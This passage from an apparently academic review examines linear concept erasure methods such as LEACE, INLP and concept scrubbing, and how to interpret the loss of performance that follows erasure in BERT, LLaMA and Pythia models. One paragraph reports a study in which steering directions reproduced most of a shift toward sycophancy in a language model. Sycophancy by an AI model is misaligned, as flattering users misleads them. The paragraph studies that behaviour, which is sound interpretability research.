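For two of the three properties, INLP removed so many directions that removing that many at random did even more damage. Its results therefore give no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. Mean Projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions and did much more damage than random removal, so Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute that damage to the missing information.

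However, removing random directions changes the vectors less than erasing a concept does, even when the number of directions is the same. In a version of the test where BERT could not see the word, removing 45 random directions left the vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals, where 1 means they point the same way. Erasing fine parts of speech left a similarity of 0.78 with Mean Projection and 0.86 with LEACE. Some of the extra damage may come from the larger edit.

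Mean Projection and LEACE leave the same information in the vectors when fitted to the same data. Yet after grammatical dependencies were erased, BERT's accuracy was 79.5 percent with Mean Projection and 86.8 percent with LEACE. Missing information can hardly explain this gap. The likelier cause is that the frozen part of BERT works better with LEACE's smaller edit. Holstege and colleagues cite this as a case where erasers with the same linear guarantee lead to different predictions because the later layers are not retrained.

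Both teams also ran a second control, supplying the correct tags again and refitting the final layer. After Mean Projection and LEACE, accuracy rose to about 97 percent, above its original level. But refitting can also adapt the layer to the edited vectors, so a stricter control would also refit it without the tags.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, also treats a change in behaviour after erasure as evidence that a model uses the erased information. Billa used LEACE to erase text information in language models that take speech as input, and concluded from the resulting loss of performance that text representations are "causally necessary". The study's methods describe only linear probes, but the greater concern is that erasure may have damaged other information too. Erasing just two acoustic quantities, pitch and energy, also hurt performance on tasks that should depend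 only on the text.

### Scrubbing every layer

Later layers can recompute a concept that was erased at an earlier layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, linear probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer. Each edit changes the vectors in all later layers, so the method fits the erasers in order. It fits an eraser to the first layer's input, edits the vectors, runs them through that layer, and repeats these steps on the output for each later layer.

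"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" scrubs part-of-speech tags, assigned by an automatic tagger, from seven language models. It uses about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4.2 million to test the models. As a control, it removes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions at every layer. It also tests spectral attribute removal (SAL), which gives the same linear guarantee as LEACE but makes a larger edit. The table gives each model's prediction loss in bits per byte of text, so lower is better. The last column is the loss from predicting every token by its overall frequency, ignoring context.

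| Model | No erasure | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

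LEACE more than doubled every model's loss, while random erasure had little effect. Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. They add that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated this reliance.

The LEACE figures may also overestimate how much the models use part of speech. After erasure, three of the four Pythia models had a higher loss than the frequency baseline, which uses no context. Missing information does not force a predictor to do worse than that, so part of the increase in loss probably comes from frozen layers receiving vectors unlike those in training. The experiment is good evidence that the models use part of speech, but the size of the increase does not measure how much they use it.

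### Surviving information when behaviour stays the same

If a model performs as well after linear erasure as before it, the model may not have used the concept, or it may be using nonlinear information that the eraser left behind. The second explanation is fairly unlikely for the phrase boundaries, because Elazar and colleagues erased them after BERT's last layer. Only the word scores remain to be computed at that point, and each score is linear in the representation, although choosing the word with the highest score is a nonlinear step.

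The risk is greater in the middle of a network, because later layers can make the information linear again. In an extreme case from *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), LEACE at the first block reduced R², the share of a quantity's variance that a linear probe could explain, from 0.903 to zero. One attention step later, R² was back at 0.909, compared with 0.912 without erasure. This recovery may not have depended on nonlinear information, because the guarantee covered only the average of the token vectors, not each vector.

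In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch to translate English into Japanese and to convert sentences into logical forms. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" only described direct objects. Part of the trained network could also handle such phrases on indirect objects, with 91 percent accuracy on both tasks. When they used concept scrubbing to erase syntax from this subnetwork, its accuracy usually fell to almost zero, but it did not when they erased grammatical dependencies from the translation model. From the accuracy that remained, they concluded that the subnetwork also relies on a solution that does not use syntax.

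Kumon and Yanaka checked the scrubbing with linear probes, so the surviving accuracy could come from syntax that remained in nonlinear form. A nonlinear probe on the scrubbed vectors would show whether any was left. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026), a study of a network that classifies particle jets, more cautiously describes the accuracy left after LEACE as an upper bound on what the network achieves without the erased concepts.

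A model may also store a concept in several places. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), adding certain directions to a language model's representations reproduced up to 98 percent of the shift towards one type of sycophancy, but removing the same directions from sycophantic responses changed the behaviour by less than 7 percent. An experimenter who only removed the directions might have concluded that they were unrelated to sycophancy.

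### Do models use what nonlinear probes recover?

Defenders of linear erasure can reply that a model may never use the information a nonlinear probe recovers. Experiments with linear signals support this reply. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a linear method could often recover a concept's parent category from Qwen3 14B, but the directions it found had little influence on the model's word predictions.

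*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a sharper separation between a probe's score and the model's prediction in Llama-3.2-1B. Switching off the internal features that contributed only to the probe's score usually changed that score but never changed the model's most likely next word. This result follows partly from the experiment's design, because the features were chosen for not contributing to the model's prediction.

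An experimenter could test a nonlinear signal in the same way by erasing it after the linear one and checking whether the model's behaviour changes further. Singh and colleagues came close to this with GPT-2 Large, which produced fewer toxic completions when they matched both the means and the covariances than when they matched the means alone. This suggests that the model's output depended on more than the means, although matching both was also a larger edit.

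Another reply is that a powerful probe may learn the label from correlated content. Hewitt and Liang, whom Elazar and colleagues cite, assigned arbitrary labels to words and found that probes often predicted them well. A probe can identify each word from its representation and memorise the label that goes with it. After linear erasure of parts of speech, an MLP could similarly identify the word "the" and output its learned label, "determiner". That would not show that the model represents determiners as a category.

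This objection is serious for interpretability, and arbitrary labels are a good control for it. It matters less for fairness, because an employer who infers gender from someone's hobbies can discriminate just as easily as one who reads it directly. It also doesn't defend a claim of independence, because if a probe can infer the label from a representation, the representation is not independent of the label.

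The strongest defense of the claim that a concept was removed is that networks may rely on linear access to it. Belrose and colleagues suggest that nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary because networks seem to store many features in linear subspaces. Each transformer layer also begins by taking weighted sums of coordinates, and LEACE generally makes image classes harder for new networks to learn. But nonlinear steps immediately follow those sums. LLaMA's MLP layers, for example, multiply one function of a vector by another, so they can compute the kind of products that a quadratic probe uses.

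In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer evidence that one concept, the correctness of an answer, is mainly linear. In nine language models, nonlinear classifiers were no better than a linear probe at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. However, the comparison used a subspace of two to eight dimensions chosen for its linear association with correctness, which could easily leave out directions along which correct and incorrect answers differ only in spread. The comparison was also made before erasure, when a strong linear signal can hide a nonlinear one. On BERT representations of biographies, for example, linear and MLP probes were almost equally accurate before LEACE, but their accuracies differed widely afterwards.

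Cho and colleagues used RLACE to erase correctness from five models and called the erased subspace "necessary" because a probe's AUROC fell to about 0.5. RLACE looks for a projection that defeats linear probes, so the drop shows that the erasure worked but doesn't show that the models need the subspace. The main text doesn't report results from a nonlinear probe after erasure. Their steering experiment is better evidence of use, because moving representations along the correctness direction changed one model's error rate by up to 9.1 points.

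Linear access is probably a better guide for a frozen model than for one that continues to train. Belrose and colleagues left open whether a model could get around LEACE during training by encoding a concept nonlinearly. Fel and colleagues kept LEACE in place while training DINOv2 and concluded that this had happened.

### What to report

A claim that a concept was removed should name the families of probes used to test it and describe how they were trained. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) aptly describes a linear probe's failure after LEACE as "reduced held-out linear accessibility, not absence of semantic information".

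The report should give both loss and accuracy for each probe, because equal class means limit only the loss. It should compare the accuracy with the majority baseline and the loss with that of the best constant prediction. It should also state how many examples of each class the researcher used to fit the eraser, train the probes and test them, and whether these sets overlapped. A probe's failure to recover the concept is more informative if the report also gives the smallest planted signal that the probe could detect with the same amount of data.

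Researchers should report results within task groups alongside overall results, because overall checks can miss the kind of leakage that He and colleagues found in the chest X-rays.

A claim about what a model uses also needs behavioural controls. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* compares the damage from each erasure with the damage from 999 matched control erasers. It accepts an erasure of a categorical concept as complete only if a linear probe on new data scores no more than two percentage points above chance. It also checks that erasing the jet's true class destroys the network's accuracy. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) adds controls with shuffled labels and Gaussian noise. Both papers use linear checks for remaining information, so they would need a nonlinear probe before treating unchanged behaviour as evidence that a model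 ignores a concept.
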